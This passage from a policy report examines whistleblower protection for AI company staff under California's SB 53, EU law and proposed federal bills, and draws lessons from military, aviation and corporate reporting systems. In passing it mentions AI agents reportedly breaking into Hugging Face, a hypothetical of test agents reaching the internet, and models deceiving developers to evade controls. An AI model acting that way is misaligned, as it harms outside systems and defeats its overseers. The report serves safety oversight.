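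SB 53 also protects disclosures only if they are made to the attorney general, a federal authority, anyone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, which matters in disputes like the one over OpenAI's October dismissals.

Employees without safety duties can rely on an older law, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. Kodama and Chen explain that it protects any employee in the state who has reasonable cause to believe that the company broke a state or federal law, including SB 53. The employee can report to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate. But the law does not protect someone who reports a danger when the company has broken no rule.

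### What must companies tell their staff and the state?

Under SB 53, a large developer must give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. It must give the employee who reported monthly updates on its investigation and the actions it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report.

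An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use this anonymous channel, but needs reasonable cause for that belief to be protected by the ban on retaliation. Someone who sincerely misreads a test result could therefore use the channel as the law allows and still lack protection if a manager works out who sent the report.

Companies must also report some incidents themselves. The table gives the deadlines in SB 53 and those that Kodama and Chen list for New York and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

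| Where | Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| California | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York, from January 1, 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
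| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

California's 15-day reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, and urgent warnings go to a suitable authority such as the police. A critical safety incident usually involves death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, the developer was not testing for that behaviour, and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably have counted only under this exception, because nobody is known to have been hurt.

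Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. But SB 53 does not list that office among the recipients to whom covered employees can safely disclose a catastrophic danger, so these employees would do better to tell the attorney general, who has a whistleblower hotline.

From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised information about the employee disclosures the office has reviewed. This should give the public its first regular figures on safety reports by AI company staff, although it will not include reports made only inside a company.

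### Protection in Europe

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, is broader than California's law in several ways. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees when they report breaches of EU law that they learned about through work. They can report directly to a public authority or, in some circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public, to the press. If they are treated badly afterward, the employer has to show that the treatment had another justification.

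Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the directive to breaches of the act. According to Kodama and Chen, this has given employees whose contracts fall under EU law enforceable protection since August 2026. They can report through the online whistleblower tool of the European AI Office, which oversees the most capable general-purpose models.

An engineer in San Francisco could use the same tool, but at greater risk. Her contract probably falls under California law, and SB 53's list of protected recipients does not include foreign regulators. The EU's code of practice might help her somewhat. In it, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have promised not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities well-founded information about systemic risks. The code counts negative evaluations as retaliation, which is better than OpenAI's own exclusion of "performance management". But she probably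 could not sue her employer for breaking these promises, and Meta has not signed the code.

### Federal law and the bills in Congress

Existing federal law could help if the safety problem also affects investors. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of publicly traded companies who disclose securities fraud or violations of Securities and Exchange Commission rules. Skipping a safety test is not in itself securities fraud, but it could become relevant if the company had assured shareholders that it ran that test on every model before using it.

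The leading proposal for AI workers is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced on May 15, 2025. The bill defines an "AI violation" to include any failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. LawAI, a legal research organisation, considers this the bill's most important feature because an employee could report such a danger without identifying a broken law. The bill also covers security lapses that could let someone steal the technology.

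Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the proposed remedies. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and then go to federal court, where she could win back her job and receive twice her lost pay, plus damages. Her employer could not use an employment contract or forced arbitration to take these rights away.

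BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists no action on the bill since it was referred to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment extends the protections to contractors, but AIWI reads the original bill as already covering independent contractors and former employees. Neither version had become law by early December 2026.

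New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, mostly resembles SB 53 but requires more detailed safety frameworks and faster incident reports. New York's existing law may matter more for whistleblowers. According to Sayidali and colleagues, most state laws protect employees only if they report a legal violation, and New York's is the exception.

Congress could also weaken the state rules. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override them, while giving AI companies a duty of care and letting the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes Senate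 talks on a bipartisan safety bill, largely prompted by an Anthropic researcher's resignation.

The effect of a federal AI law on whistleblowers would depend on its wording. Section 1102.5 is a general employment law, so the federal law might not change it. But if Congress removed the duty to follow a published safety framework, breaking the framework might no longer be illegal, and an employee who reported a breach could lose the protection she now has under Section 1102.5.

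### What the White House accord adds

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of oversight that companies training and deploying the most advanced models should have:

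1. internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment, and keep them from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems

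The accord is not legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Koch and his co-authors object that under voluntary self-policing, a company can share what it likes and hide the rest.

An external auditor would give employees another person to tell, and a board committee might hear about a problem that managers had hidden. But the four layers do not protect an employee who reports to either. If her employer fired her for talking to the auditor, she could not sue under the accord. The accord might still help her indirectly, because a company that falsely claimed to have these controls might breach SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, and she could report that.

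### An engineer finds a skipped test

Suppose an engineer at a large developer in California finds in some logs that nobody ran a required test of a new model's hacking abilities. Hundreds of her colleagues have been using the model for two weeks. The company has not released it to the public, but SB 53 still applies because a large developer's framework must cover the risks of using its models internally.

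Skipping the test probably broke the law if the published framework required it, but may have been legal if only an internal checklist did. The table shows whether California's two whistleblower laws would protect the engineer if she told the attorney general.

| Her position | The framework required the test | No law broken, but she has reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic danger | No law broken, and the danger is smaller |
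|---|---|---|---|
| Employee with safety duties | Yes, under both laws | Yes, under SB 53 | No |
| Employee without safety duties | Yes, under section 1102.5 | No | No |
| Contractor | No | No | No |

She would still be protected if she were wrong, for example because another team had run the test and stored the results elsewhere, as long as her belief was reasonable. She also doesn't need to have read the law closely, though it would help her to know whether the test appears in the published framework or only in the checklist.

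The requirement in the middle column can be hard to meet. Nobody ran the test that would have shown whether the model was dangerous, so the engineer knows her company is taking an unmeasured risk but may have no evidence that the model could cause a billion dollars in damage. She would have a stronger case if an earlier, weaker model had come close to failing the same test. An employer that avoids testing can therefore make it harder for its staff to show reasonable cause.

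The proposed federal act would help her more, because a danger can be substantial and specific without threatening 50 people. It would probably also protect her if she were a contractor. But she would still have to explain what the danger was, and "we don't know what this model can do" might not be specific enough.

In the company's Paris office, even a contractor might be protected by the Whistleblower Directive if skipping the test breached the AI Act. If it breached only the company's own checklist, she would probably have the same difficulty as her Californian colleagues.

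The company would not have to report the skipped test to California as a critical safety incident, because nothing has happened yet. The state may never find out about the skipped test unless someone inside the company speaks up.

### Proving retaliation

If the company dismissed the engineer a month after her report, she could sue under SB 53, provided she was a covered employee. She would first have to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. It would not have to be the main reason.

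The company would then have to prove, with "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This demanding standard favours the engineer more than the test that military investigators apply to reprisal complaints.

She could still lose. Suppose she copied the logs to her own laptop because she feared someone would delete them. If the company had dismissed everyone else who copied such files, it might win even though her report also angered her manager. Its defence would be much weaker if it had only warned two other engineers for doing the same. But the records of those cases belong to the company, and she might need a court order to see them.

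If the engineer reported anonymously, she may also have to prove that the person who fired her knew or suspected that the report was hers. This is one reason Kodama and Chen advise staff to consult a lawyer before disclosing anything, even internally. Many whistleblower lawyers offer free consultations.

SB 53 does include measures meant to speed things up. The engineer can ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues, and she only needs to show reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The court must consider whether her treatment would frighten her colleagues into silence, and an appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins the case, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

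An employee who is fired for reporting outside the company may still lose much that a judge cannot restore. She would normally lose access to the logs the day she is fired. If she is a foreign citizen on a work visa, she may have to leave the country before the hearing. Her friends at the company may stop answering her messages because they don't want to become witnesses.

By then, the danger she reported may also have passed or done its damage. A court that rules on her dismissal two years later can compensate her, but it will be too late to run the test before her colleagues use the model. The law therefore helps an employee who has already decided to speak more than it helps the public, which needed someone to act on her warning that week.

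### Should the law protect more disclosures?

Some limits on outside reporting are reasonable, because even an honest report can contain trade secrets or security details, and a journalist may publish what an agency would keep secret. California therefore exempts employees' reports from its public records law, and the attorney general must give strong consideration to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing the reports to other officials.

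False accusations also do harm. An engineer who sees only part of a project may accuse a manager of hiding a test that took place in another building. Requiring reasonable cause encourages employees to check their facts before they contact the state.

These arguments justify restricting where sensitive information goes and checking it carefully, but they are less convincing as reasons to exclude whole groups of workers. A contractor who tells the attorney general about a skipped test reveals no more than an employee would by making the same report. Safety staff may judge a danger better than other engineers, but the reasonable cause test already deals with poor judgement.

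The catastrophe threshold is also hard to defend. It probably prevents some weak reports, but it excludes serious ones too. An employee with good reason to think a model could kill 40 people would not meet it. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, point out that the federal government has applied the "substantial and specific danger" standard to its own employees for decades, and that courts have not required those employees to wait for a catastrophe.

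## How far does the military comparison hold for AI companies?

The military's surveys give some idea of why people don't report sexual assault. These surveys can help explain silence at AI companies only if an engineer who finds that a safety test was skipped faces similar pressures.

The military's record is more useful to AI companies as evidence of how particular arrangements change what people do than as a model to follow. For example, many victims feared their peers and stayed silent even though they could have reported confidentially. That gives an AI company a reason to check whether a confidential channel is enough for its own staff. It doesn't give the company a reason to copy the military's two types of report, because the military's rules suit an organisation with commanders, bases and its own courts, and some of them have worked badly.

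### What the two settings share

In both settings, the institution that may have done wrong also judges the complaint. A commander may have tolerated harassment in the unit, and an AI executive may have set the deadline that left no time for a test. The military at least moved the decision to prosecute to lawyers outside the chain of command in 2023. The leading AI companies still control their own reporting channels, and in that respect they resemble the military before the reform.

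Like the military, AI companies have a reputation to protect. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that a review showing a company knew of a potential harm and did not respond could help establish negligence in court. A manager may therefore prefer that nobody write down a safety concern.

The institution holds much of the evidence. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats opacity and trade secrecy as reasons to consider whistleblowing for AI in particular, and LawAI notes that employees often see wrongdoing well before the public does. An engineer may depend on her employer for proof even more than an assault victim does, because the victim has her own memory of what happened, while the engineer may know only what is in the logs.

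Unlike the military, AI companies don't train recruits in self-sacrifice. But many began as idealistic research labs, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). An employee who thinks her company is more careful than its rivals may stay silent for fear that a public complaint would help a less careful one, much as a soldier may stay silent for the sake of the unit.

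In both settings, colleagues can punish people who report. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, expect AI whistleblowers to face serious social consequences because the industry is tight-knit. Their evidence is thin, consisting mostly of remarks by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in 2024, about San Francisco gossip and a small circle of people who also spend their weekends together.

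Money may add to the pressure to stay silent. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* suggests that staff may censor themselves when everyone gains from a launch or a rise in the company's value. An engineer whose report delays a launch could cost coworkers a lot of money, whereas a sailor's report does not reduce her shipmates' pay. But peers don't always side with the employer. Curi reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns.

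Some evidence suggests that the same deterrents to reporting operate well beyond the military. Beri and Baker studied 30 well-known whistleblowing cases from 15 industries. At least 14 of the whistleblowers faced social pressure not to speak, at least 13 feared retaliation, and at least 12 doubted that anyone would act on what they said. Service members give much the same reasons for not reporting. In between 17 and 20 of the 30 cases, the whistleblower suffered retaliation.

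All 30 eventually spoke up, and most became famous for it, so these cases can't show how many people stay silent because of the same fears. But they make it unlikely that the fears come only from military life.

### Victims and witnesses

The main reason not to apply the military health findings to AI staff is that an assault victim has already been injured, while an AI employee usually reports a risk to other people. Those studies examined whether a bad institutional response added to the harm of an assault, and an engineer who finds a skipped test has no earlier trauma for an employer to make worse.

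Whistleblowing can still make people ill. Beri and Baker cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, 13 of whom reported stress-related problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. That is a good reason to offer whistleblowers support, but it doesn't show that they suffer as assault survivors do.

Threats of retaliation may deter witnesses even more than victims. A victim may need medical care or a transfer away from the man who attacked her, so a report can help her directly. An engineer who reports a skipped safety test usually gains nothing if her company then runs it. At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. A smaller threat may be enough to silence someone whose only reason to speak is her conscience.

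Managers may find a witness easier to believe than someone reporting her own experience. In *Not just hearsay and rumor*, Stubben, Burris and colleagues (2024) analysed more than two million internal reports at listed US companies. Managers were more likely to believe and act on secondhand reports, in which people passed on what they had heard, than on firsthand ones. Experiments by the same researchers suggest this is because managers suspect people who report their own experiences of acting out of self-interest.

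The engineer doesn't quite fit either group, because she read the logs herself but the people in danger are mainly strangers. A manager might have less reason to question her motives than a commander would with a victim, unless she has already argued against the launch.

### Resignation, money and visas

AI employees can resign, and some have more power over their employers than any soldier. Curi describes pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers, whom companies can't easily replace. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Researchers and other employees also say they helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers.

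That power belongs to a small elite. A contractor who checks test results has little of it, and even well-regarded researchers can overestimate how much they have, as OpenAI's October dismissals suggest.

Company shares can discourage employees from speaking up or give them the financial security to do so. According to Sayidali and colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024. But Wilson (2026) reports in *AI liquidity* that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion in shares by June 2026. Anthropic's stock market listing has since made many more of them rich, and Palazzolo asks in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether they will now leave. An engineer who has sold her shares can afford to lose her job over a report, but someone who joined last year and can't yet sell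 hers may not be able to.

Visas tie some staff more closely to their employer. Between fiscal 2021 and 2026, the US government approved 219 people for H-1B visas, which are for specialised foreign workers, at Anthropic (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*). H-1B workers who lose their jobs can stay in the country for 60 days, and the Trump administration has proposed ending that period. For them, dismissal could mean losing their home in the US as well as their salary. The figure doesn't show how many of them still work at Anthropic, and other staff may hold other visas.

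Even so, few AI employees depend on their employer as soldiers do. Grant and colleagues analysed written comments from 313 Australian veterans, many of whom felt that a carelessly handled discharge was a rejection by something like a family. One man who left in 1993 after 23 years' service still remembered that a corporal had not respected his rank. The researchers recruited through social media, so people with bad memories may have been more likely to comment. But few software engineers seem likely to resent a carelessly handled departure three decades later.

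AI staff vary much more than soldiers in how much they depend on their employer, and probably also in how much they fear speaking up. A company that surveys its staff should report the answers of contractors, visa holders and recent recruits separately, because averaging them with the answers of more confident, rich and famous colleagues could hide these groups' reluctance to speak up.

### Criminal law and lawsuits

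A soldier who leaves an abusive unit without permission can face prosecution. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court also barred service members from suing the federal government over injuries that arise from their service, and courts have often applied the rule to sexual assault. An employee of an AI company can quit without committing a crime and can usually sue, though her contract may require private arbitration.

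AI staff are worse off than service members in some respects. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that whistleblower protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones. A service member can take a complaint to an inspector general or to Congress, and the law forbids reprisal for doing so. An AI contractor in California who tells the state about a dangerous model has no comparable right.

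Fear of a military prison is therefore irrelevant to AI companies, but the military's experience with legal protection does apply. In fiscal 2025, the Defense Department's inspector general substantiated no reprisal complaints linked to sexual assault reports, which gives victims little reason to rely on the ban on reprisal. California's new law could have the same problem if the first few AI employees to rely on it lose, or win only after years in court.

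### Crimes and forecasts

People may disagree about whether an assault happened, but if it did, it was a crime. An AI safety concern may instead be a forecast that a model could help an attacker or escape its controls, and competent researchers can disagree about that without either side doing anything wrong. Beri and Baker point out that it may be hard to establish reasonable cause to believe a system is high-risk before anyone has released or used it.

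An AI company that rejects a warning has not necessarily betrayed the person who gave it, since it could reject nine forecasts out of ten for good reasons. The military's measures of how often complaints succeed also transfer badly to AI companies, because nobody can substantiate a forecast the way an investigator can substantiate an assault.

The lessons about procedure apply better to AI companies. A person who forecasts harm from a launch still needs someone with no stake in the launch to consider the forecast, an explanation if it is rejected, and protection from punishment if it proves wrong. A company can offer these even where the law does not. The questionnaire in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) lists "credible safety concerns that may not violate specific policies" as a category that a whistleblowing policy can cover.

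David Lochridge, one of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker discuss, warned his employer, OceanGate, that its experimental submersible was unsafe and lost his job in 2018. The vessel imploded in 2023, killing all five people aboard. But lists of famous whistleblowers favour those who turned out to be right, and there is no comparable list of engineers who predicted disasters that never came.

Many AI safety concerns are about questions of fact, such as whether someone ran a required test. The military comparison is much closer for these concerns than for forecasts.

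### Veterans who reported unsafe conditions

Some veterans have been in a position more like the engineer's. *Institutional Courage in Healthcare* is based on interviews at a VA centre in New Jersey with 13 veterans, eight men and five women. All had breathed smoke, dust or fumes while serving in the Persian Gulf region. They said the military had not warned them of the hazards or had not given them proper protective equipment. Some also described retaliation for reporting wrongdoing or danger.

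The veteran who lost a job after filing safety complaints was one of them. The complaints may not have been about smoke, since the published account does not give their subject. This veteran thought a well-run organisation should recognise its power over people who depend on it for their livelihood, because fear of punishment can stop them from acting bravely. Another veteran said leaders "could have pulled the plug" on dangerous conditions much sooner. The same criticism would apply to OpenAI's decision to let its hacking test continue in June 2026.

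These veterans are a closer match because the dangers threatened whole units and the institution could dispute them. A victim of assault can usually name the attacker, but someone who falls ill years after a deployment may struggle to prove that smoke caused the illness. People harmed by an AI system could have similar trouble showing which company's decision led to the harm.

The evidence is slight. The researchers approached 22 patients from their own clinic, and nine never replied. They chose people who had already reported institutional betrayal and gave them a definition of it before asking about their experiences. Nobody checked the account of the lost job against records. The researchers warn against generalising to other veterans. Their interviews show how retaliation over a safety complaint can unfold and feel, but not how often it happens.

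### Does the comparison trivialise sexual violence?

A survivor might reasonably object to seeing rape discussed beside a dispute over software testing. The engineer in such a dispute may be rich, has not been assaulted, and can find another job. Applying the term "institutional betrayal" to her case can look like using survivors' suffering to win an argument about technology.

The comparison is defensible if it is limited to how institutions handle reports and does not claim that the injuries are alike. Institutional betrayal has never referred only to sexual violence. *Institutional Courage in Healthcare* counts punishing whistleblowers and neglecting workplace hazards as forms of it. A commander who suppresses a rape report does a very different amount of harm to the person reporting than one who suppresses a report about toxic smoke, but a rule that takes decisions about reports away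 from commanders could help in both cases.

The objection does rule out some uses of the military evidence. A campaigner should not quote rates of post-traumatic stress among assault survivors to suggest that dismissed AI researchers suffer in the same way. Nor should anyone use the military's figures to make an AI dispute sound graver when evidence from banks or hospitals would make the same point. The military evidence is useful mainly because the Pentagon has asked so many people why they stayed silent. Survivors answered to improve how the military treats them, so anyone who uses their answers should remember that the problem continues.

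Some employees of AI companies also experience sexual harassment and assault. The research applies to them directly, and their complaints may go through the same channel as an engineer's safety report.

### What corporate hotlines suggest

Research on corporate hotlines is more encouraging than the military's record, and suggests that channels controlled by the employer can work. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), a George Washington University study, linked internal reports with fewer fines and lawsuits. It used records from NAVEX, a company whose service also takes Anthropic's anonymous reports.

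*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives the size of the effect in an earlier version of the study, which covered more than 900 companies' systems. It compares companies whose hotline use differed by one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average company and one with more hotline use than five-sixths of the others.

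| Period after the reports | Pending lawsuits | Total settlement amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Next year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Next three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

Companies whose hotlines received more reports did not have more whistleblowers going to regulators. Stubben and Welch conclude that a large number of reports is usually a sign that managers hear about problems early, not that the company has more problems. By the same reasoning, the long rise in sexual assault reports to the Pentagon need not mean that there were more assaults.

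Internal reports probably do often help, but the hotline may account for only part of the benefit, because companies that used their hotlines less also tended to have weaker governance and more signs of manipulated earnings.

The study is also only partly about the kind of report the engineer would make. About 55% of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment or discrimination, and 8% concerned workplace safety. Fines and lawsuits measure trouble for the company, so they would miss a danger that breaks no law and has not yet hurt anyone. They would also miss retaliation against a person who never sued, so a hotline could save a company money even if the people who used it lost their careers.

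Other research has found that company hotlines do not always work as described. Soltes (2020), in *Paper Versus Practice*, tested the hotlines of nearly 250 companies by contacting each with four invented concerns, including bribery and harassment. A fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line or an email address that bounced, and about a tenth did not respond in good time.

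A working hotline is not enough either if nobody acts on the reports. Soltes recounts that the hotline at the bank Wells Fargo received many reports about fraudulent customer accounts and that officers did nothing about them. Much the same may have happened to the warning about poor monitoring that the two OpenAI employees reportedly gave.

Speed is another difference. Soltes cites figures from a professional association of fraud examiners showing that frauds discovered through tips had lasted a median of 17 months, compared with 24 for those found by external auditors and 36 for those found by law enforcement. OpenAI's agents, however, broke into Hugging Face within days. A reporting channel that is quick for accounting fraud could be far too slow for an AI test.

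### Are there better precedents?

Several other fields match AI companies better than the military does on particular points.

| Field | Where it matches AI better | Where it matches AI worse |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Staff report technical hazards to strangers, often before anyone is hurt | Engineers understand much better how an aircraft can fail |
| Nuclear power | One failure could harm many people outside the company | Regulators license each reactor, while AI developers work under looser rules |
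| Hospitals | Staff see risks to others and may disagree about them as professionals | Harm usually reaches one identifiable patient at a time |
| Finance | Private employers, high pay, shares and confidential records | Fraud breaks a known law and often leaves a loss that someone can count |

Aviation is probably the best model for reporting near misses, because its staff can send reports to a body outside the company. Nuclear power is closer to AI in the scale of a possible disaster, but strict regulation has not always protected its whistleblowers. Beri and Baker list Arnold Gundersen, who exposed problems at the company Nuclear Energy Services, among the four people in their sample who received death threats.

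AI companies can learn more about handling professional disagreement from hospitals than from the military. *Institutional Courage in Healthcare* cites a British study in which 45% of nurses said they had raised concerns about patient care with managers, who then changed nothing. It also describes "just culture", in which an organisation treats errors as a chance to learn instead of punishing individuals. An AI company could apply this approach when an engineer forgets to run a test, but it would not suit a case where an executive ordered staff to skip the test.

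Finance is the best guide to rewards and outside reporting. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their information produces, and Beri and Baker report that its programme recovered more than $4 billion between 2010 and 2023. But in fiscal 2024 the commission received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to only 47 people. A similar programme for AI would need penalties to fund its awards, so it would do little for someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

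The history of these financial laws is less encouraging. Sayidali and colleagues point out that Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the energy company Enron collapsed, and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. They want protections for AI staff in place before a comparable disaster.

The military case is particularly useful because the Pentagon's survey also covers people who never reported, including some who told nobody. Hotline records and regulators' files begin with a report, and Beri and Baker's cases all involve people who spoke up.

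AIWI has begun to study similar questions in AI with an anonymous survey designed with Coventry University. It is asking staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta about concerns they could raise and what would stop them. Staff choose whether to take part and don't have to name their employer, so the answers may reveal common fears without showing how widespread they are at any one company.

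## What would make a reporting channel run by the employer trustworthy?

A promise not to retaliate is hard to believe, because an employee can test it only by making a report. An employer can make the promise more convincing by giving up some control over what happens to the report. The veterans in *Institutional Courage in Healthcare* found institutional courage hard to define, and often described brave individuals instead. But one wanted "a process for checks and balances", and another wanted rules with "teeth". A reporting channel needs both checks and enforceable rules, because it should work even when the manager who receives a report isn't brave.

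### Why American pilots report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. They told United, whose internal reporting programme worked as intended and warned its other pilots, but nobody warned TWA.

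The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a national reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots distrusted it because the agency asking about their mistakes could also suspend their licences. So the FAA had NASA collect the reports instead, because NASA had expertise in aviation but no power to punish pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 and has since received well over a million reports.

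A pilot who strays from her assigned altitude can send NASA a report with her name and phone number, and its analysts may call her with questions. They then return the part of the form that identifies her to her, stamped with the date, and remove other identifying details before adding the report to a public database. If the hazard is urgent, they can alert the FAA or an airline without naming her.

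The FAA may not use her report to punish her. If it learns of the mistake in some other way, such as from radar, it can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if she meets four conditions:

- She sent NASA the report within 10 days of the violation, or of learning about it.
- She did not break the rule deliberately.
- The case involved no crime, accident or lack of competence.
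- The FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years.

The stamped form proves that the reporter filed in time. Reports of accidents and crimes are not protected, and NASA passes them to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

This immunity binds the FAA but not the pilot's employer. A pilot who reports that her airline skipped maintenance gets confidentiality from NASA, but the airline could still punish her if it guessed who she was. No agency licenses AI engineers, so an AI company would have to grant the immunity itself. It could copy the main idea of keeping the people who hear about a mistake separate from those who can punish it.

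### A confidential first conversation

An engineer who finds no record of a required safety test may first want to ask someone whether she has misunderstood the logs. Her manager may be the wrong person to ask, because OpenAI, in its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), expects managers to "promptly escalate issues". This discourages managers from burying a problem, but it also means she can't count on them to keep a tentative worry private.

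A company could appoint a confidential adviser with no general duty to pass on what staff say. The adviser would explain an engineer's options, help her work out what she knows, and start an inquiry only if she asked for one. Some companies and universities already have such an adviser, called an ombuds. But in 1997 a federal appeals court refused to recognise a legal privilege for conversations with the ombudsman at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas. The adviser should therefore keep few notes and warn the engineer that a court might demand them.

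AIWI offers an outside service called Third Opinion that lets AI staff anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. It could help an engineer who wants to know whether a kind of test result is worrying, though it would help less if the answer depended on logs that only insiders can read.

There is clearly demand for a confidential option in the military, where more than a third of the reports from fiscal 2025 were still restricted at the end of the year. Nobody knows how many of those victims would otherwise have told no one, and how many would have made a full report if that had been the only option. The drawback of confidentiality is that the institution can't act on what it doesn't know. A victim of assault has a strong claim to decide for herself whether to start an investigation, but an engineer with a safety concern has a weaker one, because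 the danger is to other people while she decides.

### When the danger cannot wait

Suppose the engineer tells the adviser that agents in a running test have found a way onto the internet, and asks her to keep it secret. If the adviser agrees, the agents may break into another company's systems that night, but if she names the engineer to management, people may never confide in her again.

A workable rule is that the adviser must pass on the danger, but not the name, if serious harm could plausibly happen before the employee decides whether to report. Four conditions would limit the damage to confidentiality:

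1. If there is time, the adviser tells the employee first and lets her check the wording.
2. The adviser gives only the facts needed to stop the danger, and gives them only to someone who can stop it.
3. She reveals the name only if nobody can stop the danger without it, and only after a second person from outside the company agrees.
4. The employee gets the same protection as if she had made a formal report.

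The adviser could also be allowed to trigger the same pause that OpenAI now expects after a severe automated alert. Colleagues would then have less reason to look for an informant, because an automated alert might have caused the pause.

The company has to explain this rule to people before they talk to the adviser, and it will deter some of them, so it should apply to few cases. A report of a skipped test can wait a few days if the model is unused. If hundreds of colleagues are using the model, and an earlier version came close to failing the same test, the adviser should probably pass on the warning that day.

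### A recipient the company cannot dismiss

When an engineer makes a formal report, the person who receives it may depend on the executives it embarrasses. Even an honest recipient may then treat unwelcome reports more sceptically. An AI company could appoint the recipient for a single four-year term, fix the budget in advance, and let only an outside panel end the appointment early. Limiting the recipient to one term removes the temptation to please executives in the hope of reappointment.

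Similarly, European data protection law bars companies from dismissing or penalising their data protection officers for doing their job. But the employer still chooses the officer, and there is little evidence on whether this protection helps officers find more problems.

NASA's experience better supports a recipient entirely outside the organisation. Several AI developers could pay for one jointly, so no single company could shut it down. It could also warn the other developers about a shared hazard, which United's programme failed to do for TWA.

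A joint recipient would hold sensitive information about several rival companies, which would make it a target for spies. It could reduce that risk by reading technical evidence on each company's machines and keeping only a short record. An incompetent recipient would also be hard to remove, so the panel would need the power to act on poor work as well as misconduct.

### An investigator and decision-maker outside the accused chain

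Having an independent person receive a report does little good if the report then goes to the executive who approved the launch. If someone reports a skipped test, the investigator should be able to copy the logs before the team learns of the complaint. Someone whose bonus or promotion doesn't depend on the launch should then decide what to do. The accused managers could explain the logs, since an outsider might misread them, but they would have no say in the decision.

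A report that forecasts harm needs a different process, because there may be nobody to accuse. If the engineer thinks a model is too dangerous to release, a specialist from another part of the company could review her argument and write down the reasons for accepting or rejecting it. The engineer could then appeal a rejection to a committee of the board.

OpenAI has given such a route to Transluce, an outside non-profit that studies the behaviour of AI models. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit can take disputes directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee if OpenAI's executives do not settle them. OpenAI's reporting policy does not offer the company's own staff that route.

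The investigator should not work for the company's lawyers either. AIWI points out that OpenAI has not ruled out using attorney-client privilege to keep discussions about a report confidential. The engineer might therefore get an honest investigation but be unable to use its contents later in a retaliation case. A company could fix this by promising in advance to give her the factual findings.

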